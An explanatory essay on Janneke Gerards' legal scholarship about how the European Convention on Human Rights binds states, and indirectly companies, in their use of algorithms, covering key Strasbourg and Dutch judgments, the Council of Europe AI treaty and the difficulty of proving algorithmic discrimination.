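# Janneke Gerards on how human rights law should constrain AI and algorithms

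## Gerards' argument and the law it rests on

Janneke Gerards (born 1976) is a Dutch legal scholar who works on fundamental rights, the rights that a constitution or treaty protects. She and several co-authors argue that existing human rights law already binds states that use algorithms or let companies use them. They rely mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), the treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies to its member states. They define an algorithm as a set of instructions that turns input data into an output, which covers both simple if-then rules and systems that have learned from millions of records. They think the law protects people least well where such a system is biased and where nobody affected can find out how it reached its result.

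### The author and the works

Gerards is a State Councillor in the Advisory Division of the Dutch Council of State, where she advises government and parliament on whether draft laws are constitutional and lawful, according to her Council of Europe profile. She spends one day a week at Utrecht University as professor of European fundamental rights law. She is also a substitute member of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. An older CV from the Venice Commission lists work as a deputy judge at the appeals court in The Hague, mostly on fundamental rights cases, and a past seat on the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism. She held chairs at Leiden and Nijmegen before moving to Utrecht in April 2016, according to Utrecht University. Her other work on algorithms includes a European study of algorithmic discrimination with the legal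 scholar Raphaële Xenidis, and FRAIA, a tool Dutch public bodies use to assess how an algorithm would affect fundamental rights.

The argument began with a report commissioned by the Dutch interior ministry. In *Algoritmes en grondrechten* ("Algorithms and fundamental rights"), Gerards, Nehmelman and Vetzo (2018) asked how big data, artificial intelligence and the internet of things (everyday devices with an internet connection) might damage fundamental rights in the Netherlands. The report is a desk study based on legal literature and the judgments of European and Dutch courts, with some technical writing for background, and contains no original measurements. Gerards and her colleagues call it a "quick scan" and concede that parts of it rest on expectations and assumptions, because the effects of the technologies were still hard to predict. They looked for problems and mention benefits only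 briefly.

They also left out data protection law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because others had already studied it at length. The omission was meant to leave room for other rights.

A year later, Vetzo and Gerards (2019) condensed the report and sharpened its conclusions in *Algoritme-gedreven technologieën en grondrechten* ("Algorithm-driven technologies and fundamental rights"), an article in the law journal *Computerrecht*. Max Vetzo, the first author, was then a master's student at Utrecht. In September 2019 Gerards published a five-page column in English, *The fundamental rights challenges of algorithms*. In the abstract she calls algorithms enormously useful, for example in detecting diseases and controlling crime, but warns that they can easily interfere with fundamental rights. She returned to the equality part of the argument in a talk to lawyers in October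 2022.

### What the Convention protects

Gerards' argument rests mainly on five articles of the ECHR. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to receive information. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial before an independent and impartial court, and Article 13 guarantees an effective remedy, a procedure in which a person can have a violation of their rights examined and corrected.

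Each state has two kinds of duty under these articles. A negative obligation is a duty not to interfere with a right without justification. For example, the police may not search a home on a whim. A positive obligation is a duty to act so that people can enjoy the right in practice, even when someone other than the state threatens it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Court accepted that employers may monitor their staff's messages but expected the state to ensure they do so with care. Because only states are parties to the Convention, it reaches private companies mainly through positive obligations.

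An interference is not yet a violation. Under Articles 8 and 10 a court puts three questions to the state:

- Did the interference have a clear and accessible basis in law?
- Did it serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
- Did the harm to the right stand in reasonable relation to that aim?

Lawyers call the requirement of a legal basis "legality" and the requirement of a reasonable relation "proportionality". Vetzo and Gerards explain that, under the case law on legality, a state that monitors people with data-intensive technology needs rules that are clear enough for people to estimate the consequences and that contain safeguards against arbitrary use. People must also have adequate access to legal protection. Article 14 similarly requires an objective and reasonable justification for unequal treatment. Articles 6 and 13 instead set out what a fair procedure must offer.

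### Why algorithms cause trouble for this law

Nothing so far is specific to algorithms, so Vetzo and Gerards have to explain why a machine that follows instructions should cause more trouble than an official who follows a manual. They answer that algorithms are made by people, are not neutral, and often work in ways outsiders cannot see.

People write algorithms and, where necessary, train them, and their choices affect every later result. Some of those choices bring in the values or prejudices of the programmer or of the client who ordered the system. Bias can also enter through the data, for example when an algorithm learns from past decisions that disadvantaged a group. Big-data analysis finds correlations, some of them pure coincidence, and gives no insight into causes. An official who treats a correlation as an explanation makes an error of reasoning, however good the software is.

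Opacity, the difficulty of knowing how an algorithm reached its output, has two sources: complexity and secrecy. A self-learning system combines code with large and changing datasets, so its results are hard to predict and hard to explain afterwards. Companies and governments also often keep their algorithms secret for commercial or security reasons. The paper concentrates on self-learning systems and calls simple ones relatively transparent, but that is true only with respect to complexity, because an owner can keep a simple formula secret too.

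In her talk *Equality, AI, algorithms and automated decisions*, Gerards (2022) added speed and scale, and responsibility, to her earlier list of the human factor, the data, correlation and the black box. Both additions are sensible. A biased model may process a whole country's files, far more than a prejudiced official could handle. And when a supplier builds the model, an agency buys it and a clerk acts on its score, it is unclear who should answer for the result.

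### Four groups of rights

The 2018 report and the 2019 article sort the rights at stake into four groups, and rights in each group can be affected in ordinary situations.

Privacy is the broadest of these rights. Article 8 protects the home and private communication, as well as personal identity, autonomy and relations with other people. Vetzo and Gerards give the example of the "smart city", where connected devices collect data in real time to monitor safety and wellbeing. The Strasbourg Court has held that private life extends beyond the home, so monitoring people in the street can interfere with their Article 8 rights, in which case it needs a legal basis.

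Equality law forbids unjustified disadvantage on grounds such as ethnicity or sex, but it allows other distinctions. An insurer, for example, may charge smokers more for life insurance because they die earlier on average. Discrimination is direct when a protected ground is the only or the decisive reason for the disadvantage, and indirect when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others. Gerards and colleagues describe a company that builds profiles of people and uses them to decide who receives a job advertisement. If a profile is linked, even indirectly, to race or sexual orientation, some people will never hear of the vacancy. Because they will not know that they missed anything, the discrimination is hard to prove.

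The group of freedoms contains expression, information, religion, assembly, association and the right to vote. The authors' clearest example here is the automatic filter on a social media platform. The filter has to separate acceptable posts from unacceptable ones, and its mistakes are likely to involve borderline cases, where controversial, coarse and artistic expression tends to fall. The authors call this private censorship if the platform filters on its own initiative and indirect public censorship if the state obliges it to filter. In the Netherlands, such an obligation conflicts with a constitutional ban on restraining speech before publication.

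To illustrate the problem for procedural rights, Gerards and colleagues retell a case from the legal scholar Anne Meuwese. Schools decided which teachers to keep by using a big-data application that estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. One popular teacher scored too low and lost the job. The school could not disclose the algorithm because of its licence agreement with the programmer, not because the mathematics was difficult. A court might have been open to hearing the case, but without that information the teacher had no arguments against the decision.

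### Which problems come first

A list this long gives a ministry limited help in deciding where to start. The authors were reluctant to rank the rights because the rights overlap and the technology keeps changing. They said only that some problems were less urgent than others, and they placed equality and procedural rights at the top.

Vetzo and Gerards consider equality urgent because any algorithm may contain bias, so every new use of algorithms brings a new risk of unjustified unequal treatment. The same bias also affects the other rights, for instance when a city uses data analysis to restrict demonstrations and the restrictions fall mainly on one group. Procedural rights are urgent because people enforce all their other rights through them. Someone who cannot learn why an authority decided against them cannot show that the decision was discriminatory or that it invaded their privacy.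 In that situation, Vetzo and Gerards argue, digitalisation both raises the risk of violations and weakens the protection against them.

They gave lower priority to three worries that get a great deal of public attention. These are the chilling effect, in which people who feel watched stop saying or reading what they otherwise would; the filter bubble, in which personalised selection narrows the information a person receives; and the loss of the ability to think and act autonomously. They wrote that these were less pressing for the time being because there was no hard empirical evidence of concrete harm from any of them. The 2018 report gives a second reason for ranking some problems lower, which is that surveillance with algorithms raises much the same privacy questions as tapping a telephone or following someone in the street. The 2019 article drops that comparison, which was doubtful because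 sensors can follow everyone, whereas a police force can follow only a few people on foot.

The ranking has a weak spot, which is that the authors hold different problems to different standards. Chilling effects and filter bubbles have to wait for proof of harm. Equality goes to the top because of what algorithms are like, and in ranking it the authors offer no figures on how often algorithms discriminate. (For procedural rights they could at least point to Dutch judgments of 2017 and 2018 that had recognised the problem.)

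The report also contains some evidence of influence on voters. Gerards and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook's reminders brought about 340,000 extra people to the polls in the 2010 US congressional elections. They also cite research by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who found that a search engine could change the choices of 20% of undecided voters by adjusting its results. Neither finding refutes the ranking, because higher turnout is not obviously a harm, and Epstein and Robertson showed only what a search engine could do. Google denied that it had ever re-ranked results to sway users. Still, by 2018 the evidence for influence was better than the ranking suggests, although there was no evidence that anyone had used that influence to do damage outside an experiment.

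A further difficulty comes from the authors' own premises. They observe that voters cannot see when someone has adjusted their search results and so do not know about the manipulation. If that is right, we should expect a lack of evidence whether or not manipulation is common. The authors call procedural rights urgent because of this opacity, but it is also a reason not to read much into the silence about autonomy.

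### Teo's objection

Sue Anne Teo, a human rights researcher at Lund University, would reject the demand for evidence of concrete harm altogether. *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* (Teo, 2025) starts from the philosopher Carol Gould's view that people are free only if they have the social and material conditions for acting on their choices. On this view, human rights exist to preserve those conditions. Teo argues that AI weakens them in three ways. Systems group people by their likeness to others without giving them a say. They also reduce social problems to what a computer can score. Her example is a Spanish tool that estimates the danger to women who report abuse and gave lower scores to women without children in the household. Finally, deepfakes and algorithmic amplification undermine the shared sense of what is true that people need in order to judge and act together.

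On this last point, Teo says explicitly that nobody has to show a bad outcome. She writes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the danger of amplified misinformation lay in the uncertainty it created, whether or not fewer people got vaccinated. In her view, human rights law fails to capture this danger because it focuses on discrete injuries to identifiable people. A lawyer who ranks problems by proof of injury will therefore always rank the slow erosion of social conditions near the bottom.

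This explains well why the 2018 ranking came out as it did, but it works less well as a replacement. If no outcome counts as evidence for the erosion, it is hard to see what would count against it, or how a government could tell a serious case from a trivial one. A court weighing a restriction on a platform against the harm it prevents needs some estimate of that harm. Teo also reports that the studies of filter bubbles available when she wrote had conflicting results.

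Teo's argument also leaves the top of the ranking unchanged. She accepts that individual rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can largely deal with the harms that do occur. She also shares the worry about procedure, that people whose feeds and offers are all personalised have nobody to compare themselves with and so struggle to show that a system treated them worse. By 2022, Gerards had moved some way towards a structural view. In her talk, she called enforcement through individual claims ineffective against algorithmic discrimination and recommended monitoring and supervision instead. She also warned of new patterns of disadvantage, for example by socio-economic status, that EU equality law does not cover.

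So equality and procedural rights deserve their high ranking, but the case for ranking autonomy and access to information lower is weaker than the authors made it sound. They based that judgement on the evidence of 2018 and 2019 and called it provisional. The Convention also takes more account of social conditions than Teo suggests. In *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009) the Strasbourg Court held that a state must ensure that people have access to impartial and accurate information and to a range of opinions, which is a duty to maintain the conditions for public debate. Gerards and colleagues noted in 2018 that the case law had not yet settled whether this duty obliges a state to act against filter bubbles.

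## What states must do, including about private companies

Gerards and colleagues approach most private uses of algorithms by asking what the state must do about them. For example, it is unsettled what states must do about the company-run feeds that may create filter bubbles. They point out that banks, insurers, employers, political parties and even clubs can harm fundamental rights with the same technology that governments use. The harm to the person affected may be identical, but the legal route is different. Only states are parties to the ECHR, so a person cannot bring a complaint in Strasbourg against Google or an employer, and can complain only that the state failed to protect them.

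A state can fail in this way if its laws leave a gap, or if a national court decides a dispute between private parties without giving their rights proper weight. Lawyers call the influence of fundamental rights on relations between private parties "horizontal effect". Under the Convention this effect is strong but indirect, because the company's duties come from national law and the state must ensure that national law protects those rights adequately.

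This reasoning long predates the debate about algorithms. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the Strasbourg Court required the state to protect people against sexual assault through its criminal law. Later judgments required states to have rules that make doctors and hospitals obtain informed consent. States must also enforce such rules effectively, so a well-drafted statute on algorithms would not be enough if no one checked whether companies followed it.

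### Who in the state has to act

The 2018 report divides the work between the legislature, the administration and the courts.

The legislature must first provide a legal basis for the state's own algorithms where they limit rights. Gerards and colleagues mention police data mining, the use of connected devices in criminal investigations, and government pressure on platforms to remove posts. For surveillance, they take the standard from *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about telephone interception. As they read it, the law must set clear rules, require a check in advance, and avoid powers so broad that officials can easily misuse them. The authorities must also inform the person under surveillance afterwards, so that he or she can go to court. Vetzo and Gerards add that, under Dutch constitutional law, if parliament leaves the details to local authorities, for example in social security,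 the local rule must expressly provide for the limit on privacy. A municipality could therefore not rely on a general welfare regulation to profile benefit claimants.

The legislature must also regulate how private parties use AI and algorithms. The report is firmest on surveillance by private parties, where the case law already contains detailed requirements. For the home, the variety of information people receive, religious freedom and elections, it says only that such duties can play a role.

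The administration must be open about algorithmic interferences with rights and involve people in decisions that seriously affect them. It must also enforce the general rules and supervise compliance in both the public and private sectors. The report gives supervision a single sentence and does not say which body should do it or what powers and expertise that body would need. That is a pity, because Gerards' later view that monitoring works better than individual claims against algorithmic discrimination depends on such supervision.

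Courts have to apply fundamental rights whether the defendant is a ministry or a company. In a libel case, a civil court has to weigh the claimant's reputation against freedom of expression, using criteria set by the European Court of Human Rights. Gerards and colleagues see a similar task for courts when someone asks a search engine to stop showing old information about them. They expected such private disputes to become more common and the case law to become more refined. They also saw that this puts a heavy burden on courts, which are the institution that algorithms make hardest to use, since a claimant may be unable to see or prove what happened.

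### Monitoring at work: *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

Two judgments show how the Convention affects private companies. The first concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer at a private firm in Bucharest, which had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The firm banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with 45 pages of transcripts, including intimate exchanges with his fiancée and his brother. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

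In 2017 the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg Court's largest formation, held by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated Article 8 because its courts had not properly reviewed the firm's monitoring. They had not established whether the firm had warned Bărbulescu in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring. They also had not properly examined the firm's reasons, or asked whether it could have achieved its aim without reading the content of the messages.

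Vetzo and Gerards conclude from the case that the state must adopt rules on such monitoring. According to the 2018 report, those rules must be fairly precise and provide for advance notice and access to a court. This goes somewhat further than the judgment. The Grand Chamber gave states wide discretion over whether to pass specific legislation, and required only that the national authorities ensure adequate safeguards against abuse. A state can provide these through its labour courts if the judges ask the right questions.

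The questions apply well to algorithms. Suppose an employer buys software that scores staff on their typing, messages and calendar. A judge following *Bărbulescu* would ask whether the employees knew about it beforehand, how much it collected, why the employer needed it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and what consequences the score had. A notice that "we may monitor company devices" would hardly describe the nature and extent of such a system. But an employee with a low score may never learn that the score exists, whereas Bărbulescu knew he had been monitored because his employer handed him the transcript.

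### Comments online: *Delfi v. Estonia*

In *Delfi*, the company itself brought the complaint. Delfi, a large Estonian news portal, published an article in January 2006 about a ferry company and the ice roads that compete with its ferries. About twenty of the 185 reader comments contained threats or insults against the ferry company's main shareholder. Delfi automatically deleted comments containing certain obscene words and had a button for reporting abuse. It removed the threats and insults on the day the shareholder's lawyers asked, but by then they had been online for six weeks. The Estonian courts ordered Delfi to pay the shareholder the equivalent of €320. Delfi argued that this violated its freedom of expression.

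The Grand Chamber disagreed in 2015, by fifteen votes to two. It considered much of the content hate speech or incitement to violence, and noted that the word filter had missed it. Delfi had published the article for profit, invited comments, and let people post them anonymously. In these circumstances, the state could hold the portal liable for failing to remove clearly unlawful comments without delay, even if nobody had complained.

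Vetzo and Gerards cite Delfi v. Estonia to support the claim that managers of web forums may be expected to refuse posts that spread hatred or call for violence, and that national courts can enforce this where necessary. But the Grand Chamber said expressly that it was not dealing with discussion forums, or with social media platforms that offer no content of their own. It also decided only that Estonia was allowed to hold Delfi liable, not that every state must do so.

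The Court treated a crude automatic filter as an inadequate safeguard, which gives a portal good reason to install a stricter one. The authors worry about such filters, warning that automated moderation will remove controversial or artistic posts along with the unlawful ones. The Grand Chamber rejected the suggestion that a duty on large news portals to limit hate speech amounts to "private censorship", but it did not have to consider how many lawful comments a better filter would have deleted. A legislature that writes a removal duty into law must consider this, because it owes protection both to the person under attack and to the person whose lawful comment is deleted.

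### How much the duty demands

Vetzo and Gerards concede that it is hard to say in general what the state or a company must do, because that depends on who is responsible, which interests are involved, and how the algorithm interferes with a right. This is a large concession in work that began as advice to a ministry, but it accurately describes the law.

The Strasbourg Court decides what a state must do by looking for a "fair balance". It asks whether it is reasonable to expect the state to act, given the interests on the state's side. The 2018 report gives two examples, both about noise. In *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow wanted fewer night flights, and the Court did not require the government to limit them, partly because of the economic interests at stake. In *Moreno Gómez v. Spain* (2004), it did require action against noisy bars in a residential area,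 mainly because the authorities had neglected their own policy.

If the Court treats algorithms in the same way, a government that ignores its own rules on them will be easy to criticise, while one that has studied the matter and decided to regulate lightly for economic reasons will be much harder to fault. That could reward governments for promising little. But under *X and Y*, a serious gap in the law can itself be a violation, which limits this incentive.

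The Court has had little opportunity to say where the balance lies for AI. At a seminar reported in the European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Judge Saadet Yüksel said that it had not yet heard a case directly related to AI and human rights. The Court's president, Marko Bošnjak, said that it had many judgments on new technologies and some interesting applications pending. Judge Arnfinn Bårdsen gave the same picture in December 2025 on the law blog Verfassungsblog, in *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025). None of the Court's key judgments on digital technology, Bårdsen wrote, concerned AI as such. (The nearest is probably *Glukhin v. Russia*, on facial recognition.)

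Bårdsen explained that states have to act first to protect people because cases reach the European Court of Human Rights only after national authorities have applied their own rules. The Court will decide individual cases rather than follow a "grand Master Plan", and Bårdsen expects it to take account of any consensus that emerges in national and international law. This is a difficulty for Gerards and her co-authors, who use the case law to work out what states must do, because the Court's decisions will depend partly on what states have already done.

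The Convention still binds states in the meantime. A Dutch judge can apply the questions from *Bărbulescu* to monitoring software without waiting for a Strasbourg judgment on AI. The analogy is close when a company monitors people, but if the company ranks news or decides who sees a job advertisement, the analogy is weaker and a claimant would have to persuade the judge to extend the case law.

### A treaty on AI, and a handbook

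The Council of Europe, which the Strasbourg Court belongs to, has tried to make the duties more definite with the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. It covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, so a government cannot escape its obligations by hiring a contractor to run a welfare model.

The treaty applies to other companies only indirectly, as Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. States must "address risks and impacts" from these companies' use of AI, but may choose how. They can apply the treaty's own principles and obligations to the companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option. Ukraine chose the second, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Stoyanova finds the options hard to distinguish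 because the official explanatory report says that a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures.

The drafts of 2022 and early 2023 were much stricter. They applied directly to private actors and gave people affected by AI specific rights, including access to records, review by a human, and the right to know that they were dealing with a machine. In the draft of July 2023, the negotiators removed direct regulation of companies and most of these rights. That draft kept the right to know, but the final text no longer calls it a right. Civil society groups blamed these changes on the influence of non-European states such as the US. The negotiations were confidential, so it is difficult to establish who wanted what.

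Stoyanova argues that abstract obligations need not be weak. The treaty requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law, and its principles, such as transparency and accountability, could help judges interpret that law. The second point is plausible, since the Strasbourg Court regularly cites other treaties. But Stoyanova also says that human rights standards on AI are not yet precise. If the treaty and human rights law each rely on the other for content, someone still has to work out the detail.

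The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories a month later. The treaty was still not in force at the end of June 2026. The Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gave no date of entry into force, even for the EU. According to a Council decision that Stoyanova quotes, only the AI Act and other EU law will implement the treaty within the EU. Dutch companies can therefore expect their obligations to come from EU law.

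The Council of Europe's handbook chapter *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* applies positive obligations to AI, including where the threat comes from a private company. It describes them as particularly important because public bodies so often buy AI systems from private suppliers. States may have to pass specific laws, provide for sanctions, take practical steps against foreseeable risks, and assess and reduce the dangers a system poses to human rights. The chapter uses "may" throughout, which is reasonable because there is no judgment on AI to cite. It refers readers to the Framework Convention for the method of assessing risks.

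A 2020 recommendation by the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of the member states' governments, is firmer, though it does not bind states. The registry of the European Court of Human Rights summarises it in a background paper, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the recommendation, governments should review their laws and their purchasing of algorithmic systems, and should regulate and supervise companies to ensure that they comply with the law and respect human rights. This is close to the division of labour in the 2018 report, with slightly more detail on the supervision of companies.

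### The Dutch government's reply

The Dutch government had already responded to the report by Gerards and her colleagues. In a letter to parliament on 28 March 2019 (*Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2019), the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, praised the report, accepted that algorithms raised new and serious problems for fundamental rights, and agreed that the legislature, the administration and the courts all had a crucial part in dealing with them.

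The minister looked for solutions mainly in data protection law, which the researchers had deliberately left out. This made sense because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies directly, which the ECHR does not. The GDPR bans in principle the processing of sensitive data such as ethnicity, requires certain risks to be assessed in advance, and lets people request the data held about them. But it concerns the processing of personal data, and a company can follow its procedures and still treat one group worse than another without justification. The cabinet evidently saw this problem, because it was still investigating how data protection and equality law fit together and what this meant for enforcement.

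The cabinet's other commitments were cautious. It was exploring extra legal safeguards for the government's own use of big data, drafting guidelines to make government algorithms understandable to supervisors and courts, and preparing a policy on privacy between private parties. The minister also suggested evaluating new technologies periodically and using temporary or experimental laws where the effects were uncertain. These ideas are sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but the letter announced no bill. It would be hard to call that a breach of the Convention, because the fair-balance test leaves states so much discretion.

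Ollongren also put off deciding whether the Dutch constitution's list of rights needed amending. The minister wrote that this would require further research "at some point", but not in the short term, because the technology was still developing.

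## Finding out about and contesting an algorithmic decision

In Utrecht University's *Discriminated by an algorithm*, an undated interview, Gerards gives the example of a rejected job applicant who suspects that something went wrong when the employer used an algorithm to help choose between candidates. "Try and prove that!" she says. The applicant does not have the algorithm, and the employer can refuse to explain it because the maker owns the rights, or can avoid responsibility by saying that it merely uses the product. A judge who cannot see how the system works will also find it hard to decide the case.

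### Learning of the decision and its reasons

The applicant in the interview knows about the algorithm. Many applicants would not, because a rejection email looks the same whether a recruiter or a ranking program chose the candidates. Gerards and colleagues treat this as a problem for the right to an effective remedy. They follow the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that this right includes knowing that an algorithmic decision exists, because people cannot contest a decision they don't know about.

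*Rechtsbescherming tegen algoritmische discriminatie in Europa*, a December 2025 Council of Europe report by Xenidis on legal protection against algorithmic discrimination, looks mainly at public authorities. Finnish authorities must publish information about their automated decision systems and tell the people affected when they take a decision. But registers of such systems are still underdeveloped, so even specialist equality bodies struggle to find cases of discrimination and support the victims.

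The applicant next needs reasons for the decision, and the right of access to a court supports her claim to them. According to Gerards and colleagues, the Strasbourg Court has accepted that people cannot effectively challenge an administrative decision if the authority has not justified it adequately and openly. They conclude that any decision that interferes with fundamental rights needs sound reasons that the person affected can find out and understand. An email saying that other candidates "fitted the profile better" does not give the applicant reasons she can contest.

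A failure at this stage also weakens the other rights that the applicant would enforce through a court, which is why Gerards and her co-authors ranked procedural rights as urgent. This reasoning is strongest for rights that people have to enforce themselves. An inspector who can examine an employer's files without waiting for a complaint can find a violation even if the victim never suspected it.

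### Secrecy and the AERIUS judgments

Suppose the applicant learns about the program and sues, and the employer refuses to disclose anything because the software belongs to its supplier. Vetzo and Gerards explain that equality of arms requires fair rules on evidence and the burden of proof. Both parties must also have an equal opportunity to submit relevant material, such as expert reports, and enough time and opportunity to study and dispute what the other side submits. A claimant who cannot see the program that rejected her can do very little of this.

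Dutch courts have dealt with the problem in disputes with public authorities. In AERIUS I, the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State, 2017) heard a local conservation group's challenge to permits for six livestock farms in North Brabant. (Gerards now works in the Council's Advisory Division, which does not decide cases.) Nitrogen from the farms settles on protected peatland. The province had granted the permits under a national nitrogen programme, which relied on a calculation tool called AERIUS. The group complained that outsiders could barely see the assumptions, forecasts and calculations behind the programme and the tool.

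The court accepted that this could put the parties in unequal positions, because the programme was a "black box" to the objectors. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. People had to be able to assess this material, or have it assessed for them, and dispute it with arguments, and a court had to be able to review the permits on the basis of it. The duty to publish without a request is especially valuable because people cannot request documents they do not know about.

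On 17 August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the taxable value of property. It held that when an authority's decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions transparent and verifiable for anyone affected who wants to check them. Vetzo and Gerards cite this judgment and the two AERIUS judgments as recognition that unequal knowledge of an algorithm can breach equality of arms. (AERIUS II, decided in July 2018, concerned a new motorway.)

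A later opinion from the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), the office whose advocates general advise the Supreme Court, suggests that the demand for verifiability might even require an authority to do without a number if it cannot show where the number comes from. The opinion concerned a method of valuing buildings that uses their residual value as one factor. The advocate general suggested looking for rules that would derive this value verifiably from objective data and, if there were none, perhaps giving up and setting it at zero.

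The applicant cannot rely on these judgments directly, because her opponent is a private company and her case goes to a civil court. Gerards and colleagues found the civil courts less willing to help. In May 2017 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a lottery algorithm that allocated secondary school places. Parents whose children had lost out demanded an analysis of how the algorithm had matched pupils to schools. The court refused because the law entitled them only to particular documents, and they had asked for answers to questions. Gerards and colleagues call this formalistic. It also works against anyone facing an opaque system, because people who do not know which documents exist can only ask questions.

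EU equality law gives a rejected applicant somewhat more than the interview suggests. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice turned down a software developer of Russian origin without interviewing her or giving reasons. The EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to see information about the successful candidate. But a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that suggest discrimination, and once the facts suggest it, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. An employer who says "the supplier won't let us tell you" therefore takes a risk. It could reduce that risk by disclosing a little, such as the supplier's brochure, but the applicant would still lack the information she needs.

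### Experts and judges

If the employer does hand over the program and its documentation, the applicant needs someone who can read them. Vetzo and Gerards expect IT experts to become more important in court and warn that the parties will not always be equally able to afford them. If nobody compensates for the difference, equality of arms is again at risk. The 2018 report adds that a criminal defence lawyer working on legal aid will usually be unable to fully investigate the data analysis behind the evidence.

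Challengers who can pay for experts may also lose, and a job applicant acting alone could hardly expect to do better. In AERIUS II the Raad van State (2018) also considered the traffic forecasts for the motorway. Natuurmonumenten, a national conservation society, had hired the consultancy CE Delft to recalculate the traffic with newer growth scenarios, and argued from the results that the road was unnecessary. It lost, partly because CE Delft had not calculated the low-growth scenario that the minister considered decisive. Other objectors argued that a toll would leave the road too quiet. The court answered that a traffic model loses its validity only if its results depart too far from what one can reasonably expect, and that the objectors had not shown this.

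In AERIUS I, an independent foundation that advises the administrative courts wrote an expert report on request, and four of its experts spoke at the hearing. An expert who works for the court helps a party who cannot afford one, and also helps the judge. This seems the most practical solution to the problem of cost, though someone still has to pay for it.

Gerards and colleagues point out that if even experts cannot work out how the system reached its result, the party with the burden of proof loses, however good her case may be. They consider self-learning systems the hardest to review, because an administrative court judges a decision by the facts at the time the authority took it. If the data change constantly and the program adjusts itself, the version that produced the decision may no longer exist, and they call review almost impossible. That seems too pessimistic where the owner keeps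 records. With a copy of the program and the data from the day of the decision, an expert could rerun the case and change one input at a time, even if nobody could explain every step inside the program.

Finally, the applicant has a right to a reasoned judgment, which the parties and a higher court can follow. A judge who cannot assess the hiring program may accept its score. The applicant would then lose without learning why and would not know on what grounds to appeal.

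Gerards and colleagues illustrate the danger with an American case in which the judge himself used an algorithm. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after COMPAS, a commercial system, rated him likely to reoffend. Neither Loomis nor the judge could inspect the system. Gerards and colleagues add that a judge who blindly follows a program written by another part of the government may no longer be fully independent.

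### Why discrimination is hard to prove

Our applicant is in a relatively good position to complain of discrimination, because EU equality law mainly covers employment. Gerards noted in her 2022 talk that it does not apply to advertising or education, for example. The law also covers mistaken assumptions, so an employer who rejects a man because a program infers that he is gay may be discriminating even if the inference is wrong.

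Direct discrimination by an algorithm is difficult to show. A program that weighs dozens of factors rarely rejects anyone for one decisive reason such as sex. According to Gerards and colleagues, a rejected woman without access to the program would have to show that it would have treated an otherwise identical man differently. The program may also never use sex directly, but rely on apparently neutral data that reveal it. Someone who wants to discriminate can deliberately look for such data to hide the intention.

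If a woman cannot prove direct discrimination, she loses stricter protection. Equality statutes often allow direct distinctions by sex only in a short list of situations, while an employer can defend indirect discrimination with any sufficiently good justification.

If the applicant claims indirect discrimination, she can show that the program's results disadvantage women as a group, without having to find out whether the data, the design or later learning caused this. The employer then has to justify relying on the program. But the applicant has only her own result, and showing a group disadvantage takes results from many cases.

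In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 applications, 400 from women and 600 from men. Its program scores them on 25 factors, which include gaps in employment but not sex. The women in this group have more gaps. The program selects 40 women (10%) and 120 men (20%) for interview.

A woman with a two-year gap cannot show direct discrimination here, because the program would have given a man with the same application the same score. The figures are strong evidence of indirect discrimination, since chance would almost never produce such a large difference among 1,000 people. But the applicant does not have these figures, though the company could calculate both percentages in a minute. Suppose she manages to trace four other women and five men who applied, and learns that one of the men got an interview and none of the women did. This proves almost nothing, because a program that selected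 women and men at the same rate of 16% would produce exactly that result about one time in six.

The source code would not settle the matter either. It may not mention women at all, and the difference appears only when the program processes this particular group of applicants. Disclosure of the kind ordered in AERIUS I would help her understand the program, but to prove indirect discrimination she also needs the other applicants' results.

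Gerards' talk also covered legal responses in 31 European countries. She reported that there were few court cases, which she attributed to the problems of relying on individual claims. There were many policy initiatives, but few of them were binding or addressed discrimination.

### Explanations under newer EU law

Gerards listed the creative use of existing laws such as the GDPR among the good practices in her talk. The EU Court of Justice has since made this approach more promising. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that the GDPR entitled her to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result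 might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

This largely answers Gerards' worry that an employer could end the discussion by pointing to the maker's rights. Our applicant might learn that the program would have selected her if she had not had the two-year gap, which would give her a real argument in court. But the ruling concerns automated decisions, so an employer whose recruiter actually makes the choice can argue that it does not apply. The explanation also covers only the applicant's own data, so in the invented example she would learn about her gap but not about the 10% and the 20%.

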